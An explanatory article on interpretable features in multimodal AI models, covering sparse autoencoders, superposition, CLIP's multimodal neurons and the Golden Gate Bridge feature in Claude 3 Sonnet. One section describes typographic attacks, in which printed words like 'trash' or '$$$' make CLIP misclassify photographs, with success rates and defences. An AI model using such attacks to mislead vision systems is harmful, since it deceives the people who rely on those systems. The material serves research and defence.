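# Single interpretable features in large multimodal models, and how typical they are

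## What a feature is, and what it means to call one interpretable or multimodal

A large multimodal model is a neural network that takes both text and images as input. Internally, it works on long lists of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers look for parts of this activity that correspond to something a person can name. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that splits the first network's activity into a large set of units called features. Some features appear to stand for one recognisable thing in both words and pictures. The best-known example, from the AI company Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. But the full set of features that one sparse autoencoder learns, called its dictionary, can run to millions, and a few clear examples don't show what the rest are like.

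### From words and pixels to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a learned table to convert each token into a vector, often thousands of numbers long. In a transformer, the usual architecture for such models, each token's vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

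A transformer can also take images as input. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches, flattened each patch's pixel values into a list, and multiplied that list by a learned matrix to get a vector of the width the transformer expects. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 patches of 768 numbers each. They also added a learned vector to each patch's vector to mark its position. The transformer then processes patches just as it processes words.

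The models in the cases below combine text and images in two ways. The older design is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into one vector in a shared space. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. Each batch had 32,768 true pairs, and therefore about a billion mismatched ones. After training, CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with the text vectors of the candidate labels and choosing the closest.

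CLIP's image and text encoders are connected only at their outputs, so a unit in the middle of the image encoder never receives a text token. It can respond to a word only when the word appears in an image, such as on a shop sign.

LLaVA, the second design, feeds the picture into a language model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined CLIP's image encoder to an open language model, Vicuna, with a single matrix W, which converts each patch vector Z from CLIP into a vector H = WZ of the same width as a word embedding. They first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images, with both networks frozen. They then trained W and the language model together, on 158,000 instruction-following examples for the chatbot version, and kept the image encoder frozen. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes LLaVA with a small multi-layer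 network in place of the single matrix. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), an image becomes 576 such vectors, placed before the text tokens in one sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls these image vectors "visual words". Text and image pass through the same layers and the same residual stream, so a single unit can respond to both.

### Neurons and superposition

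The obvious units to inspect are the model's neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for layers where the architecture makes the coordinates special, typically because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This excludes the residual stream, whose coordinates are not special in this way.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It also reports one in its own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is hard to tell from such a neuron's activation which of its concepts is present.

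The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. For any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the number of unit vectors whose pairwise dot products stay within ε of zero can grow exponentially with ε²n (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). A model could therefore give each concept its own direction and store many more concepts than it has dimensions, but the concepts would interfere with one another. Suppose five concepts are represented by unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring vectors are 72° apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so if two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, reading off the first gives about 1.31 instead of 1. Such errors are tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once.

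Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks. They trained a network to compress five input properties of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were often present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They left open how far this carries over to large models, and a later section covers researchers' recent doubts.

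Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of polysemanticity without superposition. If two concepts are stored on two neurons, one on each, and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single on/off neuron must help predict the next token, and four equally likely concepts are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one concept only, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

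### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along directions that no single neuron follows, something has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to do so by rebuilding the model's activity from a few active features out of a large set. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first computes a number for every feature i from the activity vector x:

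$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can stay silent. A decoder then adds up the features' directions $d_i$, each scaled by its number, plus a constant vector b:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small on average:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

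The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, an L1 penalty, charges for every active feature, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ closes a loophole, since training could otherwise shrink every $f_i$ and stretch every $d_i$ to match, and so escape the penalty at no cost. Templeton and colleagues accordingly take the product of the two as the feature's activation. No labels enter at any point. People, or other models, work out afterwards what a feature stands for, if it stands for anything. (Many papers say "latent" where this text says feature.)

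In a two-dimensional example, three unit directions $d_1, d_2, d_3$ lie at 120° to one another, so any two have a dot product of −½. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and there are no biases.

- For the input $2d_1$, the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the negatives, the activations are (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns $2d_1$ exactly.
- For the input $d_1 + d_2$, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1. The activations are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns ½($d_1 + d_2$): the right direction at half the size.
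- For $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, the vectors cancel. The input is zero, and as Shi and colleagues note of this arrangement, no decoder of any kind can tell it from an empty one.

So three concepts fit into two dimensions as long as they rarely occur together. In the middle case, only the encoder fails, since activations of (1, 1, 0) would rebuild the input perfectly and a slower search for the sparsest combination would find them. Bricken and colleagues preferred the cruder encoder partly because a stronger method might recover things from the activity that the model itself cannot read. Real dictionaries depend on the same sparsity. In those for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest of which has about a million features, fewer than 300 features are active on an average token.

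As a side effect, the penalty pulls every activation towards zero. In the same example, if only the first feature is active, at value a, the loss on the input $2d_1$ is (2 − a)² + λa. This is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2, whereas perfect reconstruction requires a = 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with the TopK variant, in which the encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, so the loss consists of the reconstruction error alone. The researcher chooses k directly, but the same k applies to every token, however simple or complex its content.

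An autoencoder can have a low loss without learning meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature at a time could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but we would learn nothing from it. Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead features, which never activate on a large test sample (10 million tokens in both Gao's and Templeton's work). Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% with countermeasures in a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4.

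### Five claims about a feature

"Interpretable" and "multimodal" can each cover several claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | When the feature is active, the concept is usually present | A sample of activating inputs, weak activations included |
| Sensitive | When the concept is present, the feature is usually active | Examples of the concept from a source other than the feature's own activations |
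| Influential | Changing the activation changes the output in a way that fits the concept | Runs with the feature switched off or steered, beside unaltered runs |
| Multimodal | The feature responds to the same concept in text and in images | Tests of both kinds of input, with pictures that contain no lettering |
| Typical | Most of the dictionary does as well on a stated test | A random sample from the whole dictionary |

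Bricken and colleagues tested specificity on a feature for Arabic script, a convenient concept because Unicode defines which characters belong to it. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. People browsing a dictionary of features usually look only at the strongest examples, which would lead them to overestimate this feature's specificity. Strong activations do affect the model's output more, which partly justifies focusing on them.

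The same feature is not fully sensitive, because it did not fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead. Specificity and sensitivity also depend on how the feature is described. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Described as a feature for "stop", it is perfectly specific but quite insensitive, since it does not fire on most occurrences of the word. Described as a feature for "stop" in those two phrases, it may well be both specific and sensitive.

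Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure at scale, because doing so requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages directly from examples that activate a feature, without using a description of it, and counted how often the feature fired on them. In a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for further real examples, so bad imitations were not the cause. Only 2,061 of the 10,000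 features they drew survived their filters, which removed rare features and those that stopped firing once the surrounding text was cut short, so the rate of poor sensitivity among the other four-fifths is unknown.

Testing whether a feature influences the model's output requires an intervention, because the autoencoder is trained only on the model's activity, not on its output. A feature could track a pattern in the data that later layers don't use. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also pinned it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, to check that the output moved towards Arabic script. Switching a feature off on ordinary text measures what it contributes there, while steering it to a very high value shows how its direction can change the output, perhaps at a strength that never occurs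 naturally.

The main risk in calling a feature multimodal is being misled by writing inside images. A concept can reach a model as text tokens, as a photograph of the thing, or as a photograph of its written name. CLIP tends to confuse the last two. It classifies a picture of a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is printed across it. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) measured the link by using the image encoder alone to match photographs to pictures of written class names. The top match was right for 15.6% of photographs in a collection of scenes and 10.6% in ImageNet, a standard set of object photographs, compared with less than 0.3% by chance. When CLIP's text encoder was given the same names as text, accuracy was 37% and 57%. The image encoder therefore connects a word's appearance with its meaning, though loosely. It could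 also match pictures of random letter strings to the right string among 20,000 about 62% of the time, which suggests that it can read letters independently of meaning.

Interventions can also separate the two abilities. Materzyńska and colleagues learned a linear projection of CLIP's vectors that cut the matching of real written words from 76% to 1%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57% to 50%. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between patches. One group of its features responds to sets of images that look alike, and the other to images that share only similar lettering. Most heads held almost entirely one kind of feature. Directing the attention of the text-reading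 heads away from the image patches restored much of the accuracy lost to misleading words, while lowering accuracy on ordinary images by at most about one percentage point.

A feature that fires on a photograph of a street sign may be responding to the words on it. Showing that a feature responds to an object itself requires test pictures without lettering. These must also include close alternatives to check specificity, such as other bridges for a feature that seems to represent a particular bridge. A unit in CLIP's image encoder that responds to both an object and its written name generalizes across two kinds of picture, but it does not respond to text tokens. Only a unit in a shared stream like LLaVA's, or a feature trained on CLIP's shared output space, can do that.

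How typical a feature is depends on the rest of the dictionary, so studying that feature alone cannot establish it. Bricken and colleagues call the features in their detailed studies "cherry-picked", and Templeton and colleagues say that theirs are not meant to be representative. Both groups wanted to show that clean features exist, and a hand-picked example is good evidence for that. Estimating what share of features have a property requires a random sample, and samples in this field are often small. If 60 of 100 randomly drawn features pass a test, the true share could easily be 50% or 70%. The estimate also needs a stated denominator, because the share changes if dead features are excluded. In a dictionary of 1,000 features with 350 dead and 500 clean, 50% of all features are clean, or 77% of the living ones. The share can also differ between properties, since most features could be specific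 while hardly any respond to images.

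## Neurons in CLIP that responded to photographs, drawings and written names

The idea of a single unit that responds to both a person's face and their written name comes from neuroscience. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from neurons in eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The patients first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed them three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object that had set off a response.

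One cell responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to almost none of the other 80 pictures. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman (but not to other Catwomen), and to the letters "Halle Berry". The electrodes picked up 993 units, each a single cell or a few cells that the researchers could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 responded consistently to different views of the same subject, and only eight, like the Halle Berry cell, responded to both a person and that person's name.

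More recent recordings found a larger share. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 1,415 units, of which 314 responded to exactly one picture. Of those, 86 also responded to the written name, and the paper calls only these "concept cells". Some cells also respond to speech. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a follow-up study in which a cell fired in response to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

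Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell stands for one person. Some of their cells responded to two, and a half-hour session covers only a tiny part of what a patient could recognise, so the researchers would be unlikely to have found a cell's subject so quickly if it had only one. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, also challenge the classical view that these cells encode identity independently of visual features.

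### Finding the neurons

Sixteen years after the Halle Berry cell was reported, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described similar units in CLIP's image encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized version whose image encoder is a convolutional network. Such a network slides small learned filters across the picture instead of cutting it into patches for a transformer. They surveyed the neurons in the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560. These are the model's own neurons rather than features found by a sparse autoencoder, a method applied to CLIP only later.

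The researchers first examined each neuron in three ways. The simplest was to run a large collection of images through the model and pick out those that activated the neuron most, which is how Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the first multimodal neuron, the Spider-Man one. The second, feature visualisation, creates a new image by repeatedly changing its pixels to raise the neuron's activation until the neuron responds strongly. For a neuron that responds to both faces and lettering, the result tends to be a jumble, so the researchers added a term that pulls the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. Finally, they made images of English words and listed the words that activated the neuron most.

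All three methods show only the strongest responses. For a few neurons, the team therefore collected images from the whole range of activation, including negative values, and had a person sort them into categories without seeing the activations. This measures specificity at each level of activation. Goh and colleagues point out that it does not measure sensitivity, because images of a rare subject that fail to activate the neuron are hard to find among the huge number of images with activations near zero.

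### Three neurons in detail

The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume and of real spiders, to comic-book drawings and spider-shaped icons, and to the written word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. A neuron for people in the older vision model Inception v1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. The evidence for the Spider-Man neuron is a set of examples that activate it strongly, which show little about how specific it is.

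Goh and colleagues measured a neuron for Donald Trump more carefully, using about 650 hand-labelled images. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. It responded to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to "Make America Great Again" hats. The team also searched the web for photographs of Trump and ten other well-known people, each "giving a speech at a microphone", and kept only those that showed the face clearly. Photographs of Trump activated the neuron most, while those of close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly. This is a better test than looking at the images that activate the neuron most, because the photographs weren't selected by their activations and the setting stayed roughly the same. The neuron may still have responded to written names in some photographs, since a speaker's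 podium often carries the speaker's name.

Some images pushed the activation below zero, among them pictures of Martin Luther King Jr., the rapper Eminem, the video game Fortnite and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team took the top ten search results for each of those two topics without checking their activations first. Most fell roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. (These are values from before ReLU removes the negatives.)

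A third neuron responds most strongly to the written word "Ghana". The team labelled more than 400 images for it. At high activations, the images mostly showed flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are far more common, they mostly showed people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the top images would call it a neuron for a country and miss most of what activates it.

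These neurons also responded to related people and things, so Goh and colleagues compared them to topics. They avoided the term "concept neurons" because they thought it would encourage people to read too much into the neurons.

### What share of the neurons were like this

The team checked a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with recognisable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64% to 88%. That share is still high, given the expectation that superposition makes neurons hard to interpret, and some researchers returned to studying neurons in 2026 partly for such reasons. But the survey methods favour strong responses, so a neuron like the one for Ghana could seem more specific than it is.

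Goh and colleagues also sorted selected neurons from four CLIP models into families by hand, including people, regions, emotions, religions, brands, holidays, art styles, fictional universes, colours and counting. They estimated a share of neurons only for the region family. In RN50x4, 64 neurons (2.5%) had word lists whose top five words were all geographic. This test misses a Canada neuron whose list includes "hockey", so the team put the share of region neurons at about 4%, or up to 8% on a looser definition. The emotion family has "dozens" of members. The vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every model.

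The 76% figure does not show how many neurons are multimodal, because a neuron for an art style or a watermark can be interpretable without responding to any written word. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) attributes to Goh the statement that a majority of CLIP's neurons are multimodal, but the research paper reports no such count.

CLIP can also recognise things for which nobody found a neuron. OpenAI's post *multimodal neurons* reports that the model could often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated structure.

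### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to both an object and a word, writing the word on another object might make the model misclassify that object. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack and first tried it with handwritten labels on household items. They later automated it by printing a short text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the model's top answer changed to the target class.

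| Printed text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Each of these texts changed less than 9% of the image's pixels. The team chose them because they worked, so the rates don't show how well an average word would work. The team found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that responded to particular kinds of text. One neuron, for example, responded both to piggy banks and to the text "price", "cheap" and "$".

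The weakness persists in later models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which such attacks lowered accuracy by 26% on average. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP on pictures of colour words in mismatched ink, such as "red" written in blue. For 87 of 90 such pictures, CLIP's image vector was closer to the text vector for the written word than to the one for the ink colour.

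### A shared concept or a habit of reading

The attacks might work because the word and the object activate the same representation, or simply because the model has learned to read and the written word overrides the rest of the picture.

The words in the table favour a common representation. "Meow" does not appear in the class name "Siamese cat" and looks nothing like it, so matching letters can't explain the result. "Trash" is weaker evidence, because real waste containers sometimes carry that word. Region neurons also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. When Goh and colleagues gave the model a blank image and artificially raised the activation of a neuron that contributes to an emotion word, the image's match with that word in the text encoder increased. This small steering experiment shows that such neurons influence the output in a way that fits the word, at least for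 emotions.

Other results from the same work suggest that CLIP's representations partly reflect spelling. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. When the team compared pictures of single words, the closest to "France" included "French" and "Paris", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which looks like a misspelling of "Paris".

*Language-biased image classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) tested the two explanations with a method from psychology. People are slower to name a picture with a wrong word printed on it, and slower still if the word is close in meaning to the picture. Psychologists usually explain this by supposing that words and pictures activate the same representations. The researchers printed each of 150 words on each of 274 photographs. When the printed words and the possible answers were both everyday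 categories, the word changed CLIP's answer 74% of the time. But the words that changed the answer were no closer in meaning to the original label than those that did not. Printing "animal" on the photographs also shifted all of them in much the same way, with no special effect on pictures of animals. The results held for several image encoders, including RN50x4. Lemesle and colleagues concluded that CLIP does not have a shared representation for a written word and the thing pictured.

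Later work shows that transformer versions of CLIP process printed words partly separately from objects. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed wrong labels on photographs and trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the printed word from each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Switching off at most about a tenth of the attention heads raised accuracy on one set of mislabelled photographs by up to 22 percentage points and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary ones. The projection by Materzyńska and colleagues, which removes most of CLIP's ability to match written words, also raised accuracy, from 49% to 77% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels.

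However, these experiments concern attention heads or the encoder's whole output, so they don't rule out individual neurons that respond to both a word and the object it names. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) examined individual neurons and found several kinds, including some that respond to any written word, whatever its meaning or colour. Others respond to one colour, whether it appears as a written word, in the lettering or in the background. Most plausibly, then, CLIP processes written words by a partly separate route, whose output reaches some of the neurons that also respond to the thing itself. Goh's neurons are good evidence that some neurons receive both kinds of input, but the typographic attack alone is not, because a model that merely gave too much weight to written words would fail in the same way.

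### What this left open for language models

Goh and colleagues studied neurons in CLIP's image encoder, which receives text only when it appears in an image. They considered the match between CLIP's image and text encoders less interesting, because CLIP is trained directly to produce it. Their work therefore could not show whether a single unit inside a language model would respond to both a word in a sentence and a photograph.

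A language model offers a cleaner test in one respect, because text tokens have no letter shapes. If a unit responds to both a word's token and a photograph without lettering, it cannot be relying on what the word looks like. Photographs with lettering remain a problem in models such as LLaVA, which process images through CLIP and so can also recognize written words in them.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) fed images into a transformer trained only on text, and found neurons that respond to particular image content and make the model more likely to predict related words. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classified neurons as visual, text or multimodal by how they respond to real image and text tokens. In its examples, multimodal neurons respond strongly to image and text tokens that match in meaning, while visual and text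 neurons barely respond to the other kind of token.

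## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published a study of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that accepts both text and images. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder and is written 34M/31164353.

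The team usually looked for features by giving the model a short prompt and listing the features most active on one token. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Because a single mention of the bridge activates several overlapping features, further tests are needed to show what the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to.

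### Text in English and other languages

Templeton and colleagues print five excerpts from the 20 texts that activated the feature most. They are about a park next to the bridge, the guarding of the bridge, something often compared to it because of its colour, a trip to see it before sunset, and a fort below it. All five contain the bridge's English name, so these excerpts alone don't show whether the feature represents the bridge or only that phrase.

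A test in other languages helps to separate the two. The team gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In all six, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The Greek name imitates the English sounds, but the Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese names translate "golden" and "gate", so the feature can't depend on English spelling or pronunciation. The test is still small, and it is easy because the first sentence of an encyclopedia article gives its subject's name and location, while few references to the bridge are that clear.

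### Photographs

The feature fires on pictures of the bridge even though the autoencoder's training data contained no images. This suggests that Claude 3 Sonnet itself represents the bridge partly along the same direction in text and in photographs. An autoencoder trained on both kinds of input might have learned to detect two separate directions with one feature, but training on text alone would not reward this.

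However, the published evidence about images is thin:

- A figure shows example images that activate the feature at low and high levels.
- Anthropic's public summary of the study shows one image beside the examples in several languages.
- In one experiment, the team gave the model an image of the bridge and ranked the features that responded.

In the ranking experiment, some features fired strongly on many images regardless of content, so the team excluded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the most active of those that remained. Two features for San Francisco places and phone numbers came next, followed by one for landmarks and nature trails. Four features from a dictionary of millions are unlikely to all fit the bridge picture by chance. But the team used only one control image and does not report the bridge feature's rank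 before the filtering.

Templeton and colleagues also chose their example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. They do not report how many pictures of the bridge they tried, how many failed to activate the feature, or how strongly pictures of similar bridges activated it. The evidence that the feature is multimodal therefore consists of a few chosen examples, and they give no estimate of how reliably it responds to images.

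### Scoring specificity

There is much more evidence about text. To measure specificity, the team took about 1,000 of the feature's activations from the autoencoder's training data. They asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how well each text matched the feature's description, and checked some of the scores by hand. In the scoring scale below, the feature was active on the highlighted words.

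| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description has nothing to do with any of the text |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related to the text, or related to a part far from the highlighted words |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted words, or fits the text near them |
| 3 | It clearly fits the highlighted words |

The team then plotted the distribution of scores at each activation level. The strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge. Weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. Three other features, for neuroscience, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, showed the same pattern. The team had picked these four features because their subjects are easy to judge, and sampled the rest separately.

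Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the fall:

- The strength of an activation may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present.
- The feature may respond strongly to central examples of the concept and weakly to related ideas.
- The autoencoder may be unable to separate similar features cleanly.
- The directions of different features are not exactly at right angles, so other features may interfere. The model itself may then have trouble activating the feature on exactly the right text.
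- The description may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows mainly at low activations.

If weak activations stand for related ideas, they carry information and a fuller description of the feature could cover them, but if they come from interference, they are mostly noise and researchers could ignore them.

The study offers a little evidence for both views. Weak activations of the transit feature included mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts, which are at least recognisably related to tunnels. The team also found that rounding small activations down to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. This supports the idea that small activations are noise, but only weakly, because they would contribute little to the reconstruction even if they were meaningful.

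### The dispute over weak activations

Soon after the study appeared, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objected to the feature's name. Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, and the post argues that the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge according to the study's own scores. Its author estimated by eye from the published graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the activations.

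The post accepts that very strong activations correspond to the bridge, but argues that readers learn little about a typical activation because the study names the feature after its strongest examples, displays those most prominently, and steers with the feature at ten times its maximum activation. Anthropic's online feature browser also shows examples from evenly spaced bands of activation, but it gives a band with very few of the activations as much space as one with most of them.

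Templeton and colleagues had already partly answered this, writing that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that they did not expect very weak ones to mean much. A commenter on the post proposed weighting activations by size, dividing the feature's total activation on text about the bridge by its total activation on all text. An evaluation that Anthropic later described on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, also gives more weight to examples that activate a feature strongly.

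The share of a feature's activity that fits its name can depend heavily on how activations are weighted. If a feature fires 900 times at strength 1 and 100 times at strength 10, and only the strong activations concern the bridge, the name fits 10% of the activations. When activations are weighted by strength, the name fits 53% of the total, or 1,000 out of 1,900. When each activation is squared, as errors are in the autoencoder's training, the share is 92%, or 10,000 out of 10,900.

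The right figure depends on how the feature will be used. Giving strong activations more weight makes sense for describing what the feature contributes to the model's output. But the unweighted figure is the relevant one for an alarm that goes off whenever the feature is active, which would give nine false alarms for every true one. Raising the alarm's threshold to 5 would remove all the false alarms in this example, but with a real feature it would also miss any genuine references that produce only weak activations.

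Even a feature that was right only 10% of the times it activated would be informative. If one token in a million referred to the bridge, a token that activated the feature would be 100,000 times more likely than a random token to refer to it.

The post is right that the name does not describe a typical activation, but this does not undermine the narrower claim that strong activations reliably indicate the bridge. The commenter who proposed the weighting also noted that removing weak activations worsens the model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones does.

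### How often the feature misses the bridge

This evidence does not show how often the feature fails to activate on text that mentions the bridge. Templeton and colleagues could not measure this sensitivity rigorously and offered the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported an attempt to measure the sensitivity of all four features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept. The researchers counted how often each feature fired anywhere in the passages rated 9 or above. The sample had too few passages about the bridge to test its feature.

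The other three features mostly failed to fire, even on passages that people also judged highly relevant. The neuroscience feature did not fire on a passage about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system, nor did the tourist-attractions feature fire on a description of Angkor Wat. Even so, they ranked in the top 0.1% to 10% of the dictionary for sensitivity to their subjects.

Other features filled some of the gaps. One tended to fire near the word "brain", often where the neuroscience feature did not. Another, for the history of tourist attractions, fired in every passage rated 9 or above for that subject. A concept may therefore be spread over several related features, each covering some of the contexts where it appears. But the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way, and they thought the dictionaries might miss part of what the model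 represents.

The bridge feature may do better than these three, since one named structure is a much narrower subject than neuroscience. The LessWrong post suggested testing this by searching a large body of text for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each occurrence. This would show how reliably the feature responds to the name, but not to descriptions that omit it. The feature may miss some mentions of the bridge, because Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B grew, and the bridge feature comes from a dictionary about 30 times larger than their largest.

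### Steering and Golden Gate Claude

To test whether the feature influences the model's output, the team steered it. They ran the autoencoder on the residual stream vector x, set the feature's activation to a chosen value c, and rebuilt the vector. They then added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the one feature cancels out, so the new vector is

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

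where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's normal activation and $d_i$ is its direction, scaled to length 1. They made this change at every token and let the later layers run as usual. On text that does not activate the feature, it simply adds a vector of length c in the bridge direction.

The team expressed c as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data. At 10 times that maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's summary, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when asked about its physical form.

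Steering usually produced interesting results only at activation values that never occur naturally. The researchers suspect this is because related features normally activate together, whereas steering changes only one of them. At around 100 times the maximum activation, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

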